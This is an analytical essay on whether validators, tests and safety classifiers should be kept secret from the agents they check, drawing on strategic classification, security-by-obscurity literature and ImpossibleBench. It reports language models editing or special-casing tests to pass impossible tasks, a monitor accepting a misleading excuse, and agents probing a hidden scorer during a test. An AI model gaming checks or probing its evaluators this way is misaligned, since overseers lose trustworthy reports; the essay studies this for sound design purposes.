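Suppose that applicants deserve to pass if their score is at least 10, that passing is worth 1 to them, and that faking a point takes effort equivalent to losing 0.5. If the designer publishes a threshold of 10, an applicant at 9 will fake one point, because she loses 0.5 and gains 1. An applicant at 7 would lose 1.5 by faking three points, so she doesn't bother. Everyone less than 2 points below the threshold fakes enough to reach it, and the designer wrongly accepts them all.

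The designer can predict this and raise the threshold to 12. Now only applicants above 10 can reach it for less than 1, so the right people pass, except someone at exactly 10, who has nothing to gain by moving. The classifier is accurate even though everyone knows how it works. But honest applicants between 10 and 12 have to spend something to pass, even though they already qualify. An applicant at 11 spends 0.5, and one at 10.5 spends 0.75.

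This works only if the designer knows roughly what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. For example, removing the link from a message meant to spread malware is expensive because the message is useless to the spammer without it. It took only a small amount of gaming for the method to beat a standard classifier, even when the cost estimates were well off.

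The practical advice for someone building a validator is to test things that a cheat can't change cheaply. The shop's rule tests the size of each payment, which the agent can change for free by splitting. If the rule tested the total refunded on the order instead, splitting would be useless, because the total is what a dishonest agent is trying to increase. The shop could then publish the $200 limit with much less to worry about. (An agent could still spread refunds over several orders, so some gap would remain.)

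Raising the threshold also relies on the assumption that faking two points takes more effort than faking one, which is often false for software. A program that recognises a test and returns the expected answer can do this as easily for a hard test as for an easy one, so harder tests mostly burden honest programmers.

There is probably no fast general method for finding the best classifier either, since Hardt and colleagues prove that approximating it well is NP-hard for arbitrary costs. For costs like those in the example, they give a fast algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a locally optimal classifier, one that no small change improves, is probably intractable.

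### A threshold that agents have to guess

Hardt and colleagues allow that keeping the threshold secret may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy, but they call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to accuracy when agents learn a secret rule from its decisions. It cites SCHUFA, the secret German credit score, where volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the algorithm.

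In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the designer uses a classifier built to withstand gaming, like the threshold of 12, and keeps it secret. Each agent sees some other people's features and verdicts, guesses the rule, and responds to that guess. The model's "price of opacity" is the classifier's error rate when hidden minus its error rate when public. A positive price means that secrecy made the classifier less accurate.

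The example above shows how that can happen. Suppose every applicant guesses that the hidden threshold is 11, when it's really 12:

| True score | Threshold 10, public | Threshold 12, public | Threshold 12, hidden, guess of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Pays 0.75 and passes (false accept) | Fails | Fails |
| 10.5 | Passes | Pays 0.75 and passes | Pays 0.25 and fails (false reject) |
| 11.5 | Passes | Pays 0.25 and passes | Pays nothing and fails (false reject) |
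| 13 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Everyone between 10 and 12 deserves to pass but fails. This can happen even when the guess is close. If they all guessed 11.99, they would move to 11.99 or stay just above it and still fail, while a guess of 12.01 would harm almost nobody. Ghalme and colleagues warn that small errors in the agents' guesses can become large errors in the verdicts, because agents put in only as much effort as they think they need and so cluster around where they think the line is.

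They also prove a general condition. Let E be the share of agents whose verdict depends on whether the rule is public or hidden, and let *e* be the classifier's error rate when it's public. All the agents in E pass if the rule is public and fail if it's hidden. Some of them didn't deserve to pass, so secrecy corrects those verdicts, but there can't be more of them than *e*, since each was already an error under the public rule. The rest of E, at least E − *e*, are new errors. The price of opacity is therefore at least

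$$(E - e) - e = E - 2e$$

and secrecy definitely hurts if E is more than twice *e*. For example, if secrecy changes 10% of verdicts and the public classifier would be wrong 3% of the time, hiding it adds at least 4 percentage points of error.

Ghalme and colleagues then simulated applicants with data on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The classifier used six features that an applicant could plausibly change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When applicants saw only a few other cases, hiding the classifier lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When they saw 4,096 cases, far more than anyone could learn about from friends, hiding it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

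The harm fell on people with few contacts. In one simulated case, an applicant would have been approved if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she guessed wrongly what the lender wanted, changed her application and was refused. No real borrowers took part, and the "right" verdict was based on Prosper's own risk score, so the experiment shows what the theory implies for realistic data, not how borrowers behave.

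I would not read the paper as showing that secrecy always backfires, and it doesn't claim this.

The comparison is between hiding and publishing a classifier that the designer has already made stricter to withstand gaming. A designer who leaves the threshold at 10 can make fewer errors by hiding it than by publishing it. If everyone guesses 11, only applicants above 9 find it worthwhile to move, so the classifier wrongly accepts those between 9 and 10 instead of everyone between 8 and 10. If everyone guesses 9.5, those who game the classifier stop at 9.5 and are rejected, so there are no errors. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which the price of opacity is negative. They also show that a designer who knows how applicants will guess can adapt the classifier, but they consider this less realistic.

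Guesses about a hidden check also improve with repeated attempts. An AI agent can often resubmit within a second, while a loan applicant may get one attempt a year. If a hidden threshold lies between 0 and 16, an agent can locate it to within a point in four attempts by testing the midpoint and halving the range each time. A validator with thousands of features is much harder to map, but an owner who allows unlimited attempts still gradually reveals the rule.

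### When the owner wants agents to respond

The game so far treats every change an agent makes as cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that some changes are what the evaluator hopes for. A student who hears that there will be an exam may cheat, but may also study. Likewise, an AI system can do either. If the shop's agent reads that a refund can't exceed the balance and recalculates the refund, it has responded to the rule by doing its job properly.

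Kleinberg and Raghavan give the student a fixed budget of effort to divide between cheating on the test, studying, and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the two scores and chooses how much each counts towards the grade. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| One hour spent on | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
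| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2, so the student cheats. If each of the two scores counts for half, studying earns 2 and either kind of cheating earns 1.5, so the student studies. Studying remains the best choice for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds, even if the teacher announces the weights.

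Now suppose cheating and copying each earn 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gets 2.5 points on both scores, more than the 2 points on each from an hour of studying. No choice of weights can fix this, because the dishonest plan is better on everything the teacher can see.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can get the effort it wants only if the agent can't improve its scores by moving that effort to something else. When this condition holds, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to measure something new.

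Secrecy doesn't help much in this model. It may make the dishonest plan harder to find, but it also stops the rule from directing anyone towards the honest one. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

The student in this model always wants a higher grade, but most validators only accept or block. An agent that just needs to pass has no reason to do more than the minimum. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to such agents, who invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule.

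### How often language models exploit tests

The theory assumes that agents will cheat whenever they benefit from it. Language models may not, since their developers train them to follow instructions, so the assumption has to be tested by experiment. Such an experiment must distinguish cheating from honest solutions, which is hard when both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by setting programming tasks that no honest solution could pass.

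In one study, researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the task description. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers, and for one input the right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that passed had ignored its instructions.

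Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each of 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 shorter, self-contained problems, and tried them on eight models from 2025. The "one-off" version changed the expected answer in one test. The "conflicting" version kept the correct test and added another that contradicted it, so the same function call had to give two different answers.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions, while others wrote code that detected the tests and returned the expected answers.

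Hiding the tests cut the rate of successful cheating on the repair tasks to nearly zero. This is the best experimental evidence here for secrecy, but the experiment's design almost guarantees that result. A model that can't see that a test wrongly requires 3 has no reason to return 3, even if it would cheat when shown the test. The result therefore shows that the models needed to see the tests to exploit them, but not that hiding the tests made them less inclined to cheat.

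Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests often contain details the description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message. A developer who hides the tests should probably move those details into the description, or models that don't cheat will fail for lack of information.

As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues also let the models read the tests but not change them. This restored performance on the possible tasks. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent cheating that only requires reading them.

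Feedback also reveals the check. When models could see which tests had failed and resubmit, their average pass rate on the original repair tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

On the short problems, the instructions made a bigger difference than any of this. With the tests fully visible, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short problems with conflicting tests under loose instructions and on 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict instructions helped less on the repair tasks, where they reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. But giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for a human lowered its rate to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

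That last result is an argument for letting an agent see the check. The tests in these tasks were wrong, and an agent that can read a wrong test can report it. If the tests are hidden, an honest agent fails without knowing why, and the faulty tests stay in use.

Cheating rates on impossible tasks don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary work, because an impossible task leaves a model with no honest way to pass. Models do sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks too. Zhong and colleagues had other language models look for cheating in solutions to the original tasks, then read some of the flagged solutions themselves and found that most of those were cheats.

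Those monitoring models are also validators, and they miss some of the cheating. They caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the repairs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 passed an incorrect test by continuing to rely on an outdated setting, which it explained as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the explanation, although the task was to stop relying on that setting.

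In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked. Evidently, a capable agent may spend a lot of effort trying to uncover a hidden scorer, and the owner has to count that effort and its side effects among the disadvantages of secrecy.

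### Checks with almost no gap

Knowing exactly how a check works doesn't always help someone cheat it. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and supports the claim with two smaller whole numbers, 83 and 97. The validator multiplies them to confirm that the product is 8,051. A cheat who knows this procedure still can't use it to pass off a prime number as non-prime, because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give a prime.

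The two factors are a simple certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. The rule for checking them must require both factors to be greater than 1. Without that requirement, 1 × 7 would pass as proof that 7 is not prime, because the multiplication is correct and only the specification is incomplete.

Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics in general. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel doesn't rely on the author, so it doesn't matter how the author found the proof, or whether the author is a person, an AI model or a program full of bugs. If the purpose is just "this statement follows from these axioms", and the kernel has no faults, then everything it accepts meets the purpose, and knowing the kernel's code doesn't help anyone get an invalid proof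 accepted.

Hiding a proof checker therefore has little benefit and would give up a good deal of independent verification. A reader with the statement, the proof and the right version of Lean can rerun the check, and can also run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else.

Without a formal proof, checking a mathematical result depends on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and admitted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes the formal proofs that OpenAI supplied for the ten results it announced in August, which a machine can recheck.

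Some people hope to use the same approach to control powerful AI systems. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a forum post about the Safeguarded AI research programme, proposes that an AI system submit each plan with a certificate that the plan satisfies a formal safety specification. People would check the specification, which should be much simpler than the plan, and a program with a small trusted core would check the certificate.

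Readers of the post raised objections that apply to validators generally. One reader doubted that such proofs are feasible, because a realistic world model has far too many possible states. The reply was that the method could still give sound bounds on the risk. If the bounds were too loose to reassure, the plan would not be used.

It would therefore fail by false rejects. Another reader asked how to write a formal specification that rules out mass manipulation by AI-written arguments, since that seems to require first settling what people ought to believe and value. The reply was that the system would accept only factual arguments about whether a plan meets the specification, so people would have to settle the questions of value while writing it. This keeps the certificate checkable, but writing the specification remains as difficult as the reader suggested.

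### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The same difficulty exists even in mathematics, where specifications are at their most precise. The twin prime conjecture, which has no accepted proof, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose that someone formalises it as "for every number N, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than N that differ by at most 2". The mistake is easy to miss, but this version allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, with a difference of 0. Proving it therefore only requires showing that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid did over two thousand years ago. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless journalist might then report that an AI system had proved the twin prime conjecture.

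Somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to catch this mistake, because no improvement to the kernel can. That is a strong reason to publish them. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, invites outsiders to report and correct statements that don't match the original problem. An AI system looking for easy proofs can also search the collection for badly stated problems, but a "solution" to one exposes the error to anyone who reads it.

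OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows these limits at scale. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, many with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told the news site Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

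Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, on which the other two depended. It revised 14 more, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the error broke a step in the argument. Lean would not necessarily catch a wrong statement or a missing hypothesis, because although it can't verify a proof of a false statement, it can verify a proof of a true statement that differs from the result described in the manuscript's title.

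Formalising a proof also takes work, which may explain why so many manuscripts lack a Lean version. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

Mathematicians also want results to be new and to credit earlier work, but Lean checks neither. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the August results as progress on long-standing open problems. Experts who read the proofs in detail told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

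### Faults in the checker

A proof checker's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. If a single bug lets it accept a proof that 0 = 1, it will accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The only way publishing the checker's code helps a cheat is by letting them search it for such a bug.

Public code helps people trying to fix a bug as much as it helps people trying to exploit it. Faults are also easier to recognize in a proof kernel than in most validators. If the kernel accepts a false theorem, that is strong evidence of a bug, whereas a safety classifier is expected to pass some harmful pictures. Keeping the kernel small makes it practical for specialists to read all of it. Rechecking proofs with an independently written kernel also helps, because a false proof must then exploit a bug in both. This protection is weaker if the two programmers worked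 from the same mistaken description of the rules.

*A list of core AI safety problems* also asks developers to prove the checker itself correct. The post argues that this doesn't require an endless series of checkers, because people can verify the checking program by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean. They would still have to trust Lean's kernel, which many other people use and can inspect.

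A reader who looks only at whether Lean's kernel accepted a proof can also be misled. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, and a proof that assumes its conclusion as an axiom is formally valid, so the kernel accepts it. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so a careful reader checks that list along with the theorem's statement.

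## Whether hiding a safety filter protects it from attack

Publishing a proof checker does its owner almost no harm, but a safety classifier always has gaps that people seeking harmful content want to find, so hiding it seems an obvious precaution. Designers of ciphers and computer systems have argued about this kind of secrecy for well over a century. Most of them now distrust it, but their reasons apply better to some validators than to others.

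### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) roughly translates the best known as a rule that a system must "not require secrecy", so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system being used."

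Kerckhoffs and Shannon advised designers to assume that attackers know how a system works, but they did not tell owners to publish it. A cipher that would remain secure if its manual were stolen meets Kerckhoffs's requirement even if the manual is kept secret, and its users must still protect the key. Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, also say that it doesn't require an owner to disclose every detail.

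Kerckhoffs's principle forbids depending on a secret design, which engineers call security by obscurity. An owner can keep a filter's weights private without depending on that secrecy by also testing the filter hard, repairing it and suspending suspicious accounts. Skipping the testing because nobody can see the weights is security by obscurity, and it leaves the owner little protection if a copy leaks.

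Hall and colleagues grant that if two systems are equally well built, an attacker has to spend extra time working out how the one with a hidden design operates. But an attacker may still find an unpublished flaw while the owner feels safe. Secrecy also tends to make a design worse over time, because outsiders can't review it and those who find a flaw anyway may face legal threats.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by the Cambridge security engineer Anderson, describes, for example, the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect customers' PINs. For some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. In 2003, Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash machines that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed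 as expert witnesses at a trial. The three had rushed their findings out before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Nobody published an attack for 20 years, which a bank could consider a good record. But a thief could have found a flaw during that time and would have had every reason to keep it secret.

### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

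Anderson also argues mathematically that, under ideal conditions, whether a system is open or closed makes no difference to its security.

Suppose a large program has many bugs, and a given bug turns up at an average rate of ε per hour of testing. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e^(−εt). Anderson and two colleagues had shown earlier, with an argument borrowed from thermodynamics, that the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly *k*/ε, where *k* depends on the quality of the original code. In other words, there are about as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to appear as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000. To get the rate at which somebody hits any remaining bug, multiply each bug's rate by its chance of having survived and add up the results:

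$$E = \int \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{\varepsilon} \cdot e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{k}{t}$$

So doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

Now the owner hides the code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Each ε becomes ε/λ, both for the people testing the program and for the people attacking it:

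$$E = \int \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{k}{\varepsilon} \cdot e^{-\varepsilon t/\lambda}\, d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{k}{t}$$

The λ cancels. Attackers hit each bug less often, but the testers had the same handicap and so left more bugs in the program.

This holds only if hiding the code hinders testers as much as attackers, and a company's own staff can read the code. Anderson finds that if all the testing happens with the code and all the attacks happen without it, hiding the code lowers the failure rate by a factor of λ. He expects the effect to be small for mass-market software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few dozen employees. That seems less safe to assume for a safety filter, since the owner may employ most of the people who ever test it seriously.

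Anderson's formula extends easily to a mixture of staff and outside testers. If staff test with the code for *I* hours and honest outsiders test for *O* hours, an attacker needs about (*I* + *O*)/*k* hours to find a flaw in the open system and (λ*I* + *O*)/*k* hours in the closed one. As a made-up example, suppose *k* = 1, λ = 4, staff test for 1,000 hours and outsiders test for 10,000. The attacker needs 11,000 hours against the open system and 14,000 against the closed one, so secrecy helps a little. But people tend to test less when they can't see much. If secrecy reduces the outsiders' time to 1,000 hours, the attacker needs only 5,000. In this example, secrecy helps only if outsiders still test for more than 7,000 hours. An owner who wants to hide a filter for security reasons should therefore have some idea of how much honest testing secrecy will prevent.

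Anderson lists other assumptions: the program must have enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent, testers must find them at random, and the owner must fix each one immediately. In practice owners are slower, and Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Openness may also improve the code from the start, since programmers tend to be more careful when they expect others to read their work. But attackers with access to the code can see which parts are new, and new code has the most bugs.

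The model doesn't fit the shop's refund rules from earlier, because three short rules contain too few bugs to average over. Openness probably helps there, since an honest reader could notice the gap for split payments within minutes and the shop could fix it the same afternoon.

A classifier has many errors, and they may be of a kind that favours attackers. Anderson gives an extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to appear. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes only about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, which lengthens the attacker's search by only about an hour. If a classifier's errors are this numerous and individually rare, honest outsiders can't find enough of them to matter, so publishing the weights brings little benefit. Hiding the weights still makes the attacker's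 search λ times longer.

That is a good argument for secrecy, but it depends on the errors being unrelated, and a classifier's errors probably aren't. A filter that misses one harmful request is likely to miss similar ones. Related errors can help either attackers or defenders. Anderson's example is a common type of memory error in operating systems. At first, attackers could look for the same mistake everywhere, but later defenders could build tools against the whole type.

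### How many times an attacker can try

Anderson's formula doesn't account for whether the attacker can try more than once. The law professor Swire (2001) makes this the main question in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but much less well once somebody has survived the fall or told friends where the pit is. The value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, and whether they share it. Secrecy does little to protect firewalls and mass-market programs, because attackers can easily try thousands of times, learn from the attempts, and post the results online. A defender can recover some of the advantage by changing the hidden defenses between attacks.

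Secrecy is a particularly poor way to protect the refund validator. If the shop returns the reason code "REFUND_EXCEEDS_BALANCE" with each refusal, one refused request reveals the rule.

Whether hiding a classifier protects it depends on where it runs. In a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel is right about a classifier whose weights anyone can download, since the owner never sees the attempts. Swire's reply has some force for a classifier on the company's own servers, where the company can watch for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts, but less if the attacker can open another account.

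Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera without learning it is there, whereas falling into a pit reveals where the pit is. Similarly, an attacker can tell when a filter blocks a reply but not when one quietly flags it for human review, so secrecy should protect the quiet filter for longer. For the same reason, Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which made answers worse without telling the user, might well have been harder to get around than a visible block. But Swire counts accountability as a separate benefit of openness, and Fable 5's users lost that accountability when the safeguard was hidden.

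In his later article, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates what disclosure does for attackers from what it does for defenders. This gives four cases, to which the table adds examples from AI validators:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that a chatbot refuses to help build weapons | Open source: the code of a proof checker |
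| Helps attackers a lot | Military: which accounts the owner is watching | Information sharing: a new flaw in a classifier that many companies use |

Swire concludes that secrecy suits the military because an army knows who its people are and can order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when many unknown people need the fix and nobody can order them to install it. By this test, a filter on a company's own servers is like a military defence, because the company's engineers can update every copy without telling the public. A downloadable classifier is more like open-source software, whose unknown users have to install fixes themselves. However, the company's filter also faces repeated attacks that take little effort, which armies mostly don't, so the comparison supports only part of the case for hiding it.

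The model is hard to apply precisely. In a comment on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it's often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive for secrecy. A company that says it hides its filter for security may also want to protect a trade secret, and the models discussed here don't justify secrecy for that purpose.

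### Who would have found the flaw anyway, and who can fix it

When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics responded with arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that those arguments rely on special features of software. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users through automatic updates. But when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building.

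Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publishing something helps attackers by asking whether attackers would have found it anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". The width of this zone depends on what the owner publishes. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while an insight in a paper mostly helps experts who had nearly worked it out themselves.

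For defenders, the same questions apply, but it also matters whether a good remedy exists and how easily it spreads. Here is how the shop's rules and a safety classifier compare:

| Question | Refund rules | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the gaps anyway? | Yes, after a few refunds | Some would, depending on skill and number of attempts |
| Can they use what the owner publishes? | Yes, with no special skill | The weights help skilled attackers most, and overall error rates help hardly anyone |
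| Is there a complete remedy? | Usually, by changing one rule | Rarely, since retraining reduces errors but doesn't remove them |
| Does the remedy spread easily? | Yes, the shop updates one server | Yes on the owner's servers, but not to copies that others have downloaded |

The table supports publishing the refund rules, because secrecy protects them little and they are easy to repair. It also supports publishing the classifier's error rates and being careful with its weights.

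A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system to detect them. Once the detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained it on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, and a safety classifier is a kind of detector. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and their main concern is misuse that exploits how people behave, such as faking a chief executive's voice on the phone. A company can respond to attacks on a filter by retraining it, but it has no similar update for people's trust in a familiar voice.

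### How soon attackers exploit open software

Most of this is theory, and there are few measurements to test it. Ransbotham's *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* compares attempts to exploit known flaws in open and closed software, using two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for attacks. A version he presented in 2010 drew on 400 million alerts, and HITB reported that attacks on flaws in open software came three days sooner and were nearly 50% more frequent than attacks on flaws in closed software.

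That is evidence that attackers benefit from reading code, but it covers only flaws that somebody had already found. Ransbotham says that open software may be more secure initially because many readers can find flaws before release. A program with half as many flaws could be safer even if attackers exploit each one 50% more often. The alerts also include failed attempts and miss attacks that the detection system doesn't recognise. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), a post signed "dave", Aitel argued that the conclusions needed a lot more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them.

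Even if the three-day estimate is right, the value of the delay depends on how fast the owner fixes the flaw. Suppose attacks start on day 7 if the code is open and on day 10 if it's closed. An owner who fixes the flaw on day 8 avoids the attacks entirely by keeping the code closed. An owner who needs until day 40 faces 30 days of attacks with closed code and 33 with open code. Retraining and retesting a classifier may take weeks, so a delay of a few days wouldn't protect it much. Hiding a classifier could delay attacks by much more than three days, but Ransbotham's data come from conventional software and can't be used to estimate that delay.

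*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when a flaw was disclosed to the whole public at once than when disclosure was more limited. That finding concerns the disclosure of specific flaws, however, and an owner can publish a filter's design without disclosing any.

### A cipher has a key that its owner can change

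Kerckhoffs could tell designers to assume that the enemy knows the system because a cipher also has a key, which can stay secret. A modern key may be only 128 bits long, but that allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. If someone steals the key, the owner can make another in a fraction of a second. Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will. Swire describes this as an odd combination of open and closed. Anyone can study the widely used RSA cipher, but its security depends on each user's private key staying secret.

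A safety classifier has no such key. Its weights are the design, and if they leak, the owner can't just swap out a few of them but has to train a replacement. That takes time and money, and a replacement trained on the same examples will probably have many of the same gaps. The blocking threshold is short and easy to change, but it makes a poor key because it has few useful values and every change trades false accepts against false rejects.

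People also judge ciphers and safety filters by different standards. A cipher that let outsiders read 4% of messages would be useless, but OpenAI deployed image safeguards that missed 3.9% of violating pictures in its own test. Anyone who knows exactly how such a classifier works can learn something about what it misses, so a classifier can't fully satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle on its own, though a system that contains one might. Keeping the weights secret is a sensible extra if other layers would still catch the most dangerous content after a leak, but otherwise the owner is relying on obscurity.

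A rule-based validator is much more like the cipher. Once the shop limits the total refund per order, a dishonest customer gains little from knowing the rule. The shop still has to protect the order database and the passwords that let people change it, but it can replace a stolen password in a minute.

Hall and colleagues describe further ways in which AI differs from other systems that need security. Engineers can usually separate a system's design from its users' private data, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its training data. Publishing a filter's weights may therefore expose some of its training examples, which could include real customers' messages. It's also less clear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model outputs memorised personal data, whoever discovers this could reasonably warn the developer, the data's owner or the people it describes, and these parties' interests may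 conflict. Repairs are riskier too, because improving privacy can reduce performance, and a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

The last difference is that publishing the measures developers use to train an AI system and its guardrails makes those measures easier to game, but nobody can properly understand the system without knowing them. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research, where revealing how a system works doesn't in itself make it less useful. They still think publishing the measures has important benefits. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because weaknesses in biosecurity are also hard to fix.

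### The dispute over OpenAI's open classifiers

In October 2025, OpenAI released two safety classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard and let anyone download the weights. Businesses can use them to check messages against their own policies. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, an article for Fortune, Nolan (2025) asked several researchers whether releasing the weights was wise.

David Krueger, who teaches AI safety at the research institute Mila, said the release could help attackers as well as defenders, and would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Keeping other filters closed only partly protects them, because weaknesses found in open models sometimes carry over to closed ones, and people can probe a secret filter through its responses.

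Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain", but thought that sharing how defences work would eventually produce ones that are hard to get around. Krueger and Mavroudis could both be right, since they are talking about different periods. Cryptography supports Mavroudis. Hall and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST chooses ciphers through competitions in which every candidate must be fully public, and companies then use the winners even inside products whose wider design is secret. But each competition produces a cipher that people can use for years, and nobody has yet built a comparable classifier. If classifiers' errors resemble Anderson's million rare bugs, finding them one at a time won't produce one. For Mavroudis to be right, researchers would have to discover better ways of building classifiers in general, and businesses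 would have to install the improved versions, because the copies they downloaded in 2025 will keep their old gaps.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it's useful to publish tools that developers can use against less determined people. He said that he and his colleagues had recently come across a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. The article doesn't explain how they measured this, so it's unclear what the figure covers. Even if it's accurate, it describes what the most capable people can do. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its effect on that group alone, because moderately skilled people gain most from publication. Trager's division into determined and less determined people leaves them out.

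Trager is more convincing about the benefit. Without the free download, a small business that can't train its own classifier might have no filter at all, and a filter that stops only casual misuse is better than none. OpenAI can publish a classifier for others to use and still keep the filters on its own products hidden. Mavroudis thought the company probably saw little risk to its main models from the release, since it has other safeguards, including experts who continually test them.

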